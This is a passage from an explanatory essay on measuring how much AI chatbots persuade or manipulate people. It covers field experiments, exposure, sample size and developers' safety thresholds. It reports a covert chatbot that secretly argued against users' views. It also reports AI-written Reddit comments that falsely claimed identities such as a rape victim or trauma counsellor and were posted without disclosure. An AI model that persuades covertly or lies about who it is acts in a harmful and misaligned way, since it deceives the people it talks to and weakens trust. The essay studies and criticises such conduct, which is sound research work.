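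The response to the Meta advertisements is more informative than the dollar figures. The paid advertisement reached 8,253 people and produced 73 real conversations, a rate of 0.88%. A 5-point effect on 0.88% of people averages 0.044 points per person reached. The unpaid advertisement reached 14,523 accounts and produced 55 conversations, which gives 0.019 points per account. The Meta advertisements had no holdout, so these figures are predictions of an intention-to-treat effect rather than measurements. They are probably optimistic, because a university ran the advertisements and people tend to respond better to universities than to campaigns. The YouTube advertisement's effect is slightly higher, at 0.05 points per showing, even after the 99% discount.

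Chatbots have since done better against advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that four models from 2025 raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. The paper attributes the lead to more capable models. But in the 2025 experiment on the same policy, the older chatbot also raised support by 20.3 points, and the advertisement raised it by 19.1. Most of the chatbots' new lead therefore came from a weaker result for the advertisement, perhaps because the participants were different. Both studies also required people to chat with a model or watch the advertisement. If chatbots became 50% more persuasive, the estimate of 0.044 points per person reached would rise only to 0.066.

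### Whether exposure limits a chatbot's influence

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too much on a message's effect per person and too little on how many people it reaches. Others have applied this argument to chatbots. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the difficult one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that people in experiments volunteer for long conversations full of information, which voters rarely do.

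Campaigns in the 2026 American elections began using models to text voters, which provided some evidence of how many people reply. A person usually writes the first message, and the model takes over if the voter replies. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that a group supporting Chris Taylor for the Wisconsin Supreme Court texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 responded. That is about 0.9%, almost the same as for the paid Meta advertisement. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Vector Political, a firm that sells the service, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, but also that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both can be true if most replies are too short to count as conversations.

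If each of the 10,000 people in Wisconsin had a conversation with a 5-point effect, the campaign gained about 500 votes, or one for every 2,200 people it texted. Each cent that a text costs then adds $22 to the cost of each vote gained. Most races aren't close enough for 500 votes to decide them.

Tadepalli also looks for the effects in the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence against a very large effect, because nobody knows how the same races would have gone without the advertising, and generated videos are not conversations. It is even weaker evidence against a small effect. If 1.7% of voters replied to a chatbot and it moved them by 5 points, the overall effect would be less than 0.1 points, which a four-point polling error would hide.

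Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and rates current models between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. But low take-up is evidence of how hard it is to start a conversation, and a model that few people answer may still be very persuasive to those who do.

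The main reply to the exposure argument is that many people start the conversation themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in the Los Angeles mayoral race who wanted to stop one of the candidates and asked Claude for help. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another rival. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. The true share may be lower, because the survey recruited people through online advertisements and texts, and not everyone who expects to use a chatbot will do so. It could still be many times the roughly 1% who answer a campaign's chatbot.

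These voters mostly consult ordinary assistants, which aren't instructed to persuade them, and Aldahoul and colleagues found no detectable effect from models without such instructions. Campaign chatbots are told to persuade voters but reach few people. A popular assistant could reach many more if its developer, or someone who gained control of it, told it to persuade them. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that someone could gain control of an assistant and use it this way. If 15% of voters discussed an election with such an assistant and it moved them by 5 points, the effect across all voters would be 0.75 points, about 17 times the estimate for the paid Meta advertisement.

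The exposure argument is even weaker for commerce. If customers already use a bookseller's chatbot to find books, the bookseller doesn't have to persuade them to open it, and all of them may get the sales pitch.

An experiment that randomizes invitations would miss most of this influence. People who already ask a chatbot about elections or books are always-takers, so the complier effect excludes them. To measure the effect on them, the company has to let everyone use the chatbot and randomize how it behaves.

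## Running the test in the field

In the eight-week experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) let all 3,160 participants use a chatbot and randomized how it behaved. One group used a custom chatbot that secretly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

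Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The 21-point shift in the open conversation makes it unlikely that the stealth effect was small because these participants were unusually stubborn or because the survey was too crude to detect a change. In the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, four models raised support for a different policy by a similar amount, 20.3 points.

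Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli had reached a similar view eight days earlier from election results, which, unlike Kalla's experiment, have no comparison group. The experiment's stealth result is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes participants who never mentioned the policy.

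### Why the stealth chatbot had so little effect

The policy may rarely have come up, the covert arguments may have been weaker than the open ones, or their effect may have faded before the survey. If the policy rarely came up, someone who wanted to influence users could choose a more popular subject, but that would help less if arguing covertly weakens the arguments.

The stealth effect was about 9% of the open conversation's effect (0.034 / 0.36). As a rough approximation, that figure is the product of three others:

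relative effect = share of people who raise the subject × strength of the covert argument compared with the open one × share of the effect that lasts until the survey

Fading alone probably can't explain a figure as low as 9%. Suppose the effect on attitudes fades at a steady rate, with 40% left after a month, roughly as in the *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If people bring up the policy evenly throughout the eight weeks, an average of about 48% of the effect would remain at the end. Even if everyone brought it up only on the first day, about 18% would remain, twice the observed figure.

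With 48% remaining, the other two factors must multiply to about 0.2. That could mean that a fifth of the participants raised the policy and the covert arguments worked as well as the open ones, or that everyone raised it and the covert arguments were a fifth as strong. The calculation is rough, because an effect as small as 0.034 could be largely chance and several covert conversations with the same person might add up. It also assumes that the survey came soon after the open conversation.

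Participants may also have agreed out of politeness (a demand effect), which would have inflated the open conversation's result. The table lists data that would help tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Useful data | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The subject rarely came up | A record, in every group, of who mentioned the policy and when | Few mentions, but a much larger effect among people who mentioned it |
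| Covert arguments are weaker | An extra group assigned to discuss the policy once with the stealth chatbot | A smaller effect than the open conversation had, measured equally soon |
| The effect faded | Random dates for switching the stealth behaviour on and off | A larger effect when the stealth period ended just before the survey |
| Politeness inflated the open result | An extra group told which answer the researcher hopes for | Answers that shift noticeably towards it |

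As with ghost ads, researchers should compare people who brought up the policy with the stealth chatbot to people who brought it up with the unmodified chatbot.

None of this would show how much the secrecy contributed. To measure that, the experiment would need a chatbot that announces, whenever the policy comes up, that it is about to argue for the other side. Subtracting this chatbot's effect from the secret version's would give the effect of hiding the aim. The secret version's small effect is evidence about how well it persuaded people, but doesn't establish whether it manipulated them.

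The result is also specific to one economic policy and a chatbot that waited for it to come up. Another chatbot could steer conversations towards the policy, or slant its answers on dozens of related subjects. In commerce, chances to promote a product come up all the time, as they did for the chatbot that pushed sponsored e-books. And because Kalla compared the stealth chatbot with an ordinary one, the result leaves out any influence that ordinary chatbots have on their users' politics.

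### When the platform chooses the audience

Researchers who don't run their own chatbot can test model-written messages by buying advertisements. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, did this on Meta's platforms in Britain. To promote a Guardian travel article, three models wrote advertisements aimed at women, men, adults under 25 and adults over 54.

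For each group, the researchers compared five versions. One was an image without text, and another was an advertisement written for everybody. The other three were personalized. One adapted the tone to the group, one added themes associated with the group, and one emphasized parts of the article likely to interest it. The researchers used Meta's A/B testing tool, which makes a separate part of the audience eligible to see each version. Each version reached between 482 and 816 people.

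Personalization did not significantly increase the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on the advertisement. In the test on older adults, 14% responded to the version with an adapted tone and 19% to the one written for everybody. The researchers also surveyed another 200 older adults, who most often expected their peers to prefer the adapted version.

The experiment doesn't show whether the advertisements persuaded anyone, because it had no holdout and liking an advertisement is very different from changing one's mind. El Fraihi and colleagues also warn that the differences between versions can't be attributed to the text alone, because Meta randomises only which version each person is eligible to see. Its delivery software then selects which eligible people see that version, favouring those it predicts will respond to it.

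Different kinds of people then see each version, as in the earlier example of the shoe and sea turtle advertisements. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery. It can reverse a test's result. Suppose a campaign tests an honest advertisement for a petition against one designed to frighten people. Among undecided people, 10% sign after the honest advertisement and 8% after the frightening one. Among people who already support the cause, the figures are 30% and 28%. The honest version is better by 2 percentage points in both groups. But if the platform shows the honest version to equal numbers of each group, while supporters make up 80% of those who see the frightening one, the overall signing rates are 20% for the honest version and 24% for the frightening one, and the campaign would wrongly conclude that fear works better.

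El Fraihi and colleagues measured how much an advertisement's text affects who sees it. They ran advertisements for the same article without telling Meta whom to target. The image alone reached an audience that was 63% male. Adding text in a tone adapted to women reduced this to 54%. Text in a tone adapted to older adults reduced the share of people over 54 from 14% to 8%, the opposite of its intended effect. Changing a few sentences therefore changed the audience, which a comparison of texts needs to hold constant.

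Statistical adjustment helps little, because platforms report results only by broad categories such as age and gender, while the software selects people on much finer distinctions. Braun and Schwartz note that platforms also have little incentive to turn off this selection during a test, because showing each ad to its most receptive audience benefits both the platform and the advertiser. Many academic studies rely on these tools anyway, and *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how researchers describe the tools.

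A lift test avoids the problem if the advertiser compares everyone eligible for the advertisement with everyone in the holdout, because the software's choices are then part of the treatment. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues analysed large datasets from Meta in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) and concluded that Meta's lift tests give valid causal results. They also found that researchers can reduce divergent delivery in A/B tests enough to compare advertisements meaningfully.

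If one advertisement has a higher lift than another, the reason may be its text or the audience that the software found for it. A campaign can decide which to buy without knowing the reason, but someone investigating whether deception persuades better than honesty needs to know it.

Chatbot researchers can avoid this problem by using the same advertisement for everyone and randomizing what the chatbot does after a person clicks, as described earlier. Companies that test on their existing users can have the same problem with notifications. If software sends reminders to the people most likely to respond to each version, the only fair comparison is one that covers everyone assigned to each version, and its result includes the effect of the reminders.

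### When treated people influence the holdout

The petition example has so far assumed that one person's conversation with the chatbot doesn't affect anyone else. But someone the chatbot persuades to sign may then persuade their husband, who is in the holdout, to sign too. Statisticians call this interference. It raises the holdout's signing rate, which makes the chatbot look less influential than it is.

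Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If a bookseller's chatbot persuades customers to buy the last discounted copies of a novel, customers in the holdout can't buy them, and the gap between the groups grows by more than the sales the chatbot added. Training the model during the test can also cause interference, because what it learns from conversations in the treatment group could change how it talks to the holdout. The company should therefore keep both versions fixed until the test ends.

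The usual remedy is to randomize groups of people who influence each other, such as households, towns or clusters of friends. Everyone in a household then gets the same version of the chatbot, and the husband no longer contaminates the comparison. The cost is precision. People in the same group tend to resemble each other, so a second person from one household adds less information than a stranger would. For groups of equal size, the standard approximation is

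effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of people, m is the number in each group, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how similar people in the same group are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. The table uses invented but plausible values of ρ for an experiment with 10,000 people.

| What the coin toss assigns | People in each group | ρ | Effective sample size |
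|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1 | – | 10,000 |
| Households | 2 | 0.3 | about 7,700 |
| Towns | 100 | 0.02 | about 3,400 |
| Regions | 1,000 | 0.01 | about 900 |

Randomizing households has relatively little downside, and it prevents interference between the people who probably talk to each other most. Randomizing regions captures more of the influence between friends and colleagues, but the last row has only ten regions. If a scandal breaks in one of them during the test, it affects a fifth of the treatment group or a fifth of the holdout. Regional boundaries also do little to contain influence that spreads online.

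Researchers sometimes want to measure interference itself, and they can do so with a two-stage design that randomizes towns first and then people within them. Suppose a company keeps its chatbot out of some towns, and 20% of people there sign the petition. In the other towns, it gives the chatbot to a random half of the residents. There, 30% of the people who get the chatbot sign, and 23% of their neighbours who don't get it sign. Comparing these two groups gives an uplift of 7 points. Comparing each group with the towns without the chatbot shows that it raised signing by 10 points among people who had it and by 3 points among their neighbours, an average of 6.5 points for the whole town.

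In an experiment with a few thousand people scattered across a country, hardly any participants know each other, so they are unlikely to influence each other and distort the comparison. But the experiment misses any influence participants have on people outside it. If a company changes its chatbot for everyone, people will hear the same arguments from the chatbot and from friends who use it, and the total effect could be larger than the experiment suggests.

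### Persuasion that a chatbot replaces

People who discuss a petition with a chatbot might otherwise have discussed it with a canvasser. If so, the chatbot's net effect is smaller than its effect compared with no contact. Suppose that, compared with no contact, talking to the chatbot raises the signing rate by 5 percentage points and talking to a canvasser raises it by 4. If 40% of the people who talk to the chatbot would otherwise have talked to a canvasser, the chatbot's net effect is 5 − 0.4 × 4, or 3.4 percentage points.

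This displacement can be large. In the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, replacing the campaign advertisement with a chatbot would add 6.8 points rather than the full 20.3. Even that figure assumes everyone who would have watched the advertisement is willing to chat. Since only about one person in a hundred answers a campaign's chatbot, a campaign that moved its advertising budget to chatbots could persuade fewer people than before.

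How much a chatbot displaces depends on how people use it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that American campaigns were trying out AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. A chatbot displaces very little if it contacts voters whom nobody would otherwise have reached, but if it takes over from volunteers, it displaces most of what they would have achieved.

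A field experiment automatically accounts for some displacement, because people in the holdout keep watching advertisements and talking to canvassers, while a control group in a survey experiment spends that time on a neutral task. But if a campaign pays for its chatbot by cutting television advertising, the holdout sees fewer advertisements too, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how much persuasion the campaign lost through the cut. To measure that loss, the campaign could randomly assign regions to receive either its usual advertising or the chatbot, spending the same amount on each.

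Displacement can change how much manipulation occurs without changing the vote. If a chatbot that lies replaces an equally persuasive honest canvasser, the net uplift is zero, but more people are deceived. An honest chatbot that replaces equally persuasive but misleading advertisements could reduce manipulation.

### The Reddit experiment

The best-known field experiment on persuasion by language models was run without its subjects' consent. Anonymous researchers at the University of Zurich ran it on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a symbol called a delta.

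*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a preliminary write-up, describes AI-written comments on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the poster's past posts. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style. For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, a model picked the best, and a semi-automated account posted it without disclosing that it was AI-written.

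Personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, replies in the forum's style 9%, and human comments 3%. Only the three kinds of model reply were randomly assigned, so the experiment doesn't support the write-up's claim that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people. Comparing the three suggests that imitating the forum's style made replies less persuasive and that guessing personal details added little, although about 160 posts per condition are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from personalization.

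The comparison with humans is weaker. Human users chose which posts to answer, and the 3% includes careless comments, while each of the models' replies was the best of 16. The researchers partly addressed this by showing that the personalized replies also beat the success rates of 98% of the forum's most experienced users. Even the randomized comparisons could be biased, because the researchers discarded 583 posts, more than half, that were later deleted, and the kind of reply may have affected whether an author deleted the post.

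The experiment could have measured uplift if the researchers had left some posts alone at random and compared how often post authors in each group awarded a delta to anyone. This would have accounted for displacement, because an author whom the AI persuaded might otherwise have given the delta to a human who made the same point later. The comparison would still have covered only people who came to the forum to hear the other side, and a delta doesn't show that the new opinion lasted.

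### What the replies contained

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses 1,532 comments that became public after the experiment. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked samples of the labels. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a past trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or studies. In 44%, the AI used a vivid example in place of evidence about how common something was.

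A language model has no profession or past trauma, so these claims were deceptive. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, public disclosures indicate that the researchers had told the models not to prioritize ethical considerations. The false claims are strong evidence of propensity, at least for models with instructions like these. But the archive doesn't record which condition each comment belonged to, and nobody randomized whether a reply included a false identity, so the experiment can't show whether the false identities won any deltas that honest arguments would not have.

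Jaidka and Ahmed also report that the AI appealed to authority far more often than humans on the forum do. Their figures for humans come from other studies, not the same discussions, so differences in topic could explain part of the gap.

### Why the experiment drew condemnation

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Their announcement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI content. The moderators also objected that the researchers had profiled users and had switched to personalized arguments without going back to the university's ethics commission, which had approved value-based ones.

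The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University questioned whether the forum could still serve its purpose if users no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Losing that trust also harms users who never received an AI comment, so asking each post's author for consent would not have been enough to address the harm.

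The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal, but later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics commission promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

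### What researchers lose by asking

The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but would have refused this experiment. Requiring their consent would therefore rule out some studies. The moderators pointed to OpenAI's use of a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions as a more ethical way to test persuasiveness. That method doesn't deceive users, but it only measures how convincing a model's arguments look.

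Consent also affects the results of the studies that remain possible. People who agree to take part may be more trusting than people who refuse, and participants who expect manipulation may be more alert to it. Participants may also avoid subjects such as politics with a chatbot they know researchers supplied, which would give a stealth chatbot fewer opportunities to manipulate them than in ordinary use.

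Researchers can limit these losses by asking for broad consent. They could tell people that their chatbot may sometimes try to influence their opinions during the next two months, and that they will get a full explanation at the end. Participants would know what kind of risk they were accepting without knowing the subject or the date, and many would probably stop watching for it after a few weeks. They could withdraw their data after the explanation.

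Researchers could measure the effect of the warning with a harmless choice, such as which of two free museums to visit. They would randomly give some participants the broad warning and others a precise one, then compare how much the same chatbot sways each group. If the precise warning makes little difference, alertness probably doesn't distort the results much. The experiment couldn't measure how a persuasive chatbot affects people who refuse to take part, because that would require testing them without consent.

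## Sample size and the claim that a model has no effect

An incremental effect can be large enough to matter and still too small for an experiment to detect. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on advertisements. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide, so a typical advertiser couldn't tell an excellent investment from one that lost much of the money spent.

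Advertising experiments need many customers because customers' spending varies far more than an advertisement changes it. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), Lewis and Rao considered a typical retail campaign costing 14 cents per customer. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per customer to earn a 25% return. But customers spent $7 on average over the two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy rarely and spend a lot when they do. An experiment with 2 million customers would have about a 95% chance of detecting that such a campaign had any effect. With 200,000 customers, it would miss the effect 74% of the time.

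Finding out whether a campaign was worth its cost is even harder. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median campaign would have needed to be nine times larger to do so. For a 10% return, the median retail campaign would have needed to be 61 times larger.

### How many people an experiment needs

For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition, a common rule of thumb is

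n per group ≈ 16·p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the share of people who act and δ is the true uplift, both as proportions. With this many people, the experiment has an 80% chance (80% power) of a statistically significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

The 16 comes from the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth. For the difference between two groups of n people each, the standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Andrew Gelman notes in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that 80% power requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ², where 2 × 2.8² is about 16. The table applies the rule with p = 0.5.

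| True uplift | People per group | Where an effect of this size has come up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | Attitudes after an assigned conversation |
| 5 points | 1,600 | The effect assumed for each chat with a campaign's chatbot |
| 1 point | 40,000 | Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot |
| 0.044 points | About 20.7 million | Predicted effect per person reached by the paid Meta advertisement |

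Hackenburg and colleagues note in their petition study that earlier experiments found effects of 10 points or more on attitudes. A few hundred people per group are enough to detect effects that large. But because the rule divides by δ², low take-up greatly increases the sample needed. When fewer than one person in a hundred has the conversation, the average effect across everyone is over 100 times smaller than the effect on those who do, and the experiment needs nearly 13,000 times as many people.

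The Wisconsin campaign that texted 1.1 million voters could not have measured its own effect, even if it had kept half of them as a holdout and observed every vote. The smallest uplift it could have reliably detected is about 0.27 percentage points, six times the uplift suggested by its reply rate. That smaller uplift, about 500 extra votes, would still have mattered in a very close race.

Companies often keep the holdout small, which increases the number of people an experiment needs. With 10% of people in the holdout, it needs about 2.8 times as many people in total as with an even split. Rare outcomes also require larger samples. Detecting a 10% relative lift takes 6,400 people per group if 20% of people would act anyway, but about 158,000 if only 1% would.

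### Using what people thought beforehand

Much of the variation in people's final answers comes from what they already believed. If researchers ask for their opinions before the conversation, they can predict each person's final answer and compare only the part that the prediction misses. For an outcome with standard deviation σ, the rule becomes

n per group ≈ 16·σ²(1 − R²)/δ²

where R² is the share of the variance that the baseline answers explain. Detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the size of the stealth chatbot's effect, takes about 13,800 people per group without baseline answers. If they explain 80% of the variance, it takes about 2,800.

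The Kalla study had 3,160 participants in three groups, or about 1,050 per group if the groups were equal. Even when baseline answers strongly predict later ones, an experiment of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.055 standard deviations or more.

An R² of 0.8 requires a correlation of about 0.9 between the earlier and later answers. That is realistic for a set of questions asked twice within an hour, but less so for a single question asked twice, eight weeks apart. Actions are harder to predict than opinions, because few people have a record of signing similar petitions. Lewis and Rao adjusted for customers' past purchases where they had the data, and their confidence intervals were still very wide.

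Researchers should adjust only for information recorded before random assignment, since adjusting for anything the model could have influenced can remove part of the effect. Asking for opinions just before the conversation draws participants' attention to the study's topic, so it helps to ask a week earlier.

### Why comparisons between groups cost so much

An experiment large enough to detect an average effect is usually far too small to show that the effect differs between groups. Suppose the model raises petition signing by 12.5 points among newcomers and 7.5 points among past signers, two groups of equal size. The average effect is 10 points, and the difference between the groups is 5.

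Gelman argues that detecting the difference between two groups' effects takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect. Each group's effect is estimated from half the participants, so it is noisier than the average effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors. This makes the standard error of the difference twice that of the average effect. He also assumes the difference is half as large as the average effect, so it is four times smaller relative to its standard error, and detecting it takes 4², or 16, times the sample. In the petition example, detecting the average effect would take about 600 people in total, and detecting the difference would take about 9,600.

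The multiplier depends on the assumption that the difference is half the average effect, which Gelman presents as a reasonable default. If the effects in the two groups were 15 and 5 points, the experiment would need four times as many people as it would to detect the average effect, and if they were 20 and 0, it would need no more. The multiplier is larger when one group is small. If people thought to be vulnerable make up 10% of the sample and the difference is again half the average effect, the experiment needs about 44 times as many people. Recruiting equal numbers from both groups brings the multiplier back to 16.

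An experiment with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect a difference between groups that is half as large. When such a difference is statistically significant, the estimate is on average more than three times the true difference. A finding that a model manipulates older people much more than younger people may therefore be mostly noise, and a finding of no difference is very weak evidence that the model affects both groups equally.

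### Topics, prompts and persuaders are samples too

Researchers who test a model on three policies usually want to know how it persuades people about policies in general. Adding participants makes the results for those three policies more precise, but the policies themselves may be unusual. If researchers pick topics at random and divide participants evenly between them, the standard error of the average effect across all topics is roughly

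√(τ²/k + 2σ²/n)

where k is the number of topics, τ is the standard deviation of the true effect from topic to topic, and n is again the number of people per group. The table uses invented values for a 100-point opinion scale, with σ = 30 and τ = 4.

| People per group | Standard error with 3 topics | Standard error with 100 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 2.3 points | 0.6 points |

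With only three topics, recruiting ten times as many people barely improves the estimate. The real uncertainty is even larger, because the researchers have to estimate how much the effect varies between topics (τ) from just three results. Even with unlimited participants, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 points either side of the estimate.

Hackenburg and colleagues used 707 issues in the *Levers* experiments, so their average probably depends little on which issues they chose. Google DeepMind's evaluation of harmful manipulation had 10,101 participants but only three policies per country. It also covered investments and health supplements, and Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one domain poorly predicted results in another. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In one health comparison, people were less likely to strengthen their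 belief after talking to the model than after reading the information cards. Part of the gap between domains may come from the cards, which were unusually persuasive in the health experiments.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The differences on public policy don't necessarily mean that Indians respond differently to manipulation, because the policies discussed also varied by country. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, for example.

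The same applies to prompts and human persuaders. The contest between models and human experts, first published as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), had only 18 canvassers in its charity experiment, all from one firm. Recruiting more donors would not show how well other firms' canvassers perform.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

If an experiment finds no significant effect, the effect may be absent or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. If safety tests treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect, a developer's model is more likely to "pass" the fewer people the developer recruits.

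No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than some amount that matters. Drug researchers developed these tests to show, for example, that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Before collecting data, whoever runs the test chooses that amount, Δ. They then assume that the true effect is at least that large, and reject this assumption only if the data would be surprising if it were true. They do this for both positive and negative effects, and the model passes if the 90% confidence interval for its effect lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

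When only an increase would be harmful, researchers need only the upper side. At the 5% level, the condition is

estimated uplift + 1.645 × standard error < Δ

The left side is the upper confidence limit, which would fall below the true effect in only about 5% of repeated experiments. Suppose a regulator has decided in advance to allow a chatbot to raise purchases of a risky investment by less than 2 percentage points, and that 20% of the holdout group and 20.5% of the treatment group buy it. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the size of the experiment.

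| People per group | Upper limit | Significantly above zero? | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.8 points | Yes | Yes |

The smallest experiment shows no significant effect, but it can't rule out an uplift of 3 points, so the chatbot fails. The largest shows a significant effect, but the chatbot passes because the effect is smaller than the threshold. This gives developers a reason to recruit more people. For an 80% chance of passing, they need about 5,000 people per group if the chatbot has no effect, and about 8,800 if the true effect is 0.5 points.

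Aldahoul and colleagues made a claim of this kind when they showed that the effect of uninstructed models was below the smallest effect they had declared meaningful in advance. Kalla's result can also support such a claim. If the three groups were equal in size and adjusting for baseline answers didn't improve precision at all, the upper limit for the stealth chatbot's effect would be about 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment may be too small to show that the stealth effect differs from zero, but it is good evidence that the effect is less than a third of the open conversation's effect of 0.36.

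An upper limit applies only to what the experiment sampled. If a developer claims that its model is safe on all topics, the standard error has to include the variation between topics. With three topics and 10,000 people per group in the earlier table, this would add almost 4 points to the upper limit. Passing the test shows that the uplift is small, but the model may still have been dishonest. To set an upper limit on how much manipulation adds to the uplift, researchers can apply the same test to the difference between the unrestricted and truthful versions of a model.

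### Who should set the threshold

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model's ability to manipulate people "shows no significant uplift versus prior models" and does not reach the company's alert threshold. The first claim has the weakness described above, since a small enough test would have found no significant uplift even if there were one. The second is more useful, provided the upper limit and not just the estimate is below the threshold. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, its general rule is to treat the model as if it might have, which puts the burden of proof in the right place.

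But Google also sets the threshold. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if a model reaches an alert threshold and Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, its response may include changing the threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. A threshold that the developer can raise after seeing the result offers much weaker protection than one fixed in advance. There is still a reasonable case for flexibility, because research on manipulation is young, an early threshold may be badly chosen, and a developer knows its product better than outsiders do.

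Statistical convention doesn't provide a suitable threshold either. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no other basis for choosing one use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test. With 100 people per group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations, so a developer following this advice could dismiss an effect as large as that of Kalla's open conversation.

The threshold should depend on how much harm is tolerable and how many people use the product. If 10 million people a year ask a chatbot about the risky investment, an uplift of 2 points means 200,000 extra purchases. A regulator that would tolerate only 10,000 would need a threshold of 0.1 points. Showing that the uplift is below that threshold would take about 2 million people per group, even if the chatbot had no effect. Only the largest companies could run such a test. A smaller company would have to say that it can't show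 its chatbot meets the standard, and rely on other safeguards such as restricting what the chatbot may recommend.

A regulator or another body independent of the developer is therefore better placed to choose the threshold, using the developer's data on use and likely harm. Any change to the threshold should apply only to later models. Developers should also publish the estimate and its standard error, so that people who would tolerate less harm can apply a stricter threshold to the same data.

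## Estimating and checking who is moved

Suppose a petition experiment includes two groups of equal size. In group A, 60% sign after talking to the model and 55% sign without the conversation. In group B, 30% sign after it and 10% sign without it. A conventional model predicts who will sign, so it ranks group A higher, much as US Bank's response model favoured customers who would have bought anyway. An uplift model ranks group B higher because the conversation raises signing by 20 percentage points in group B and by only 5 in group A.

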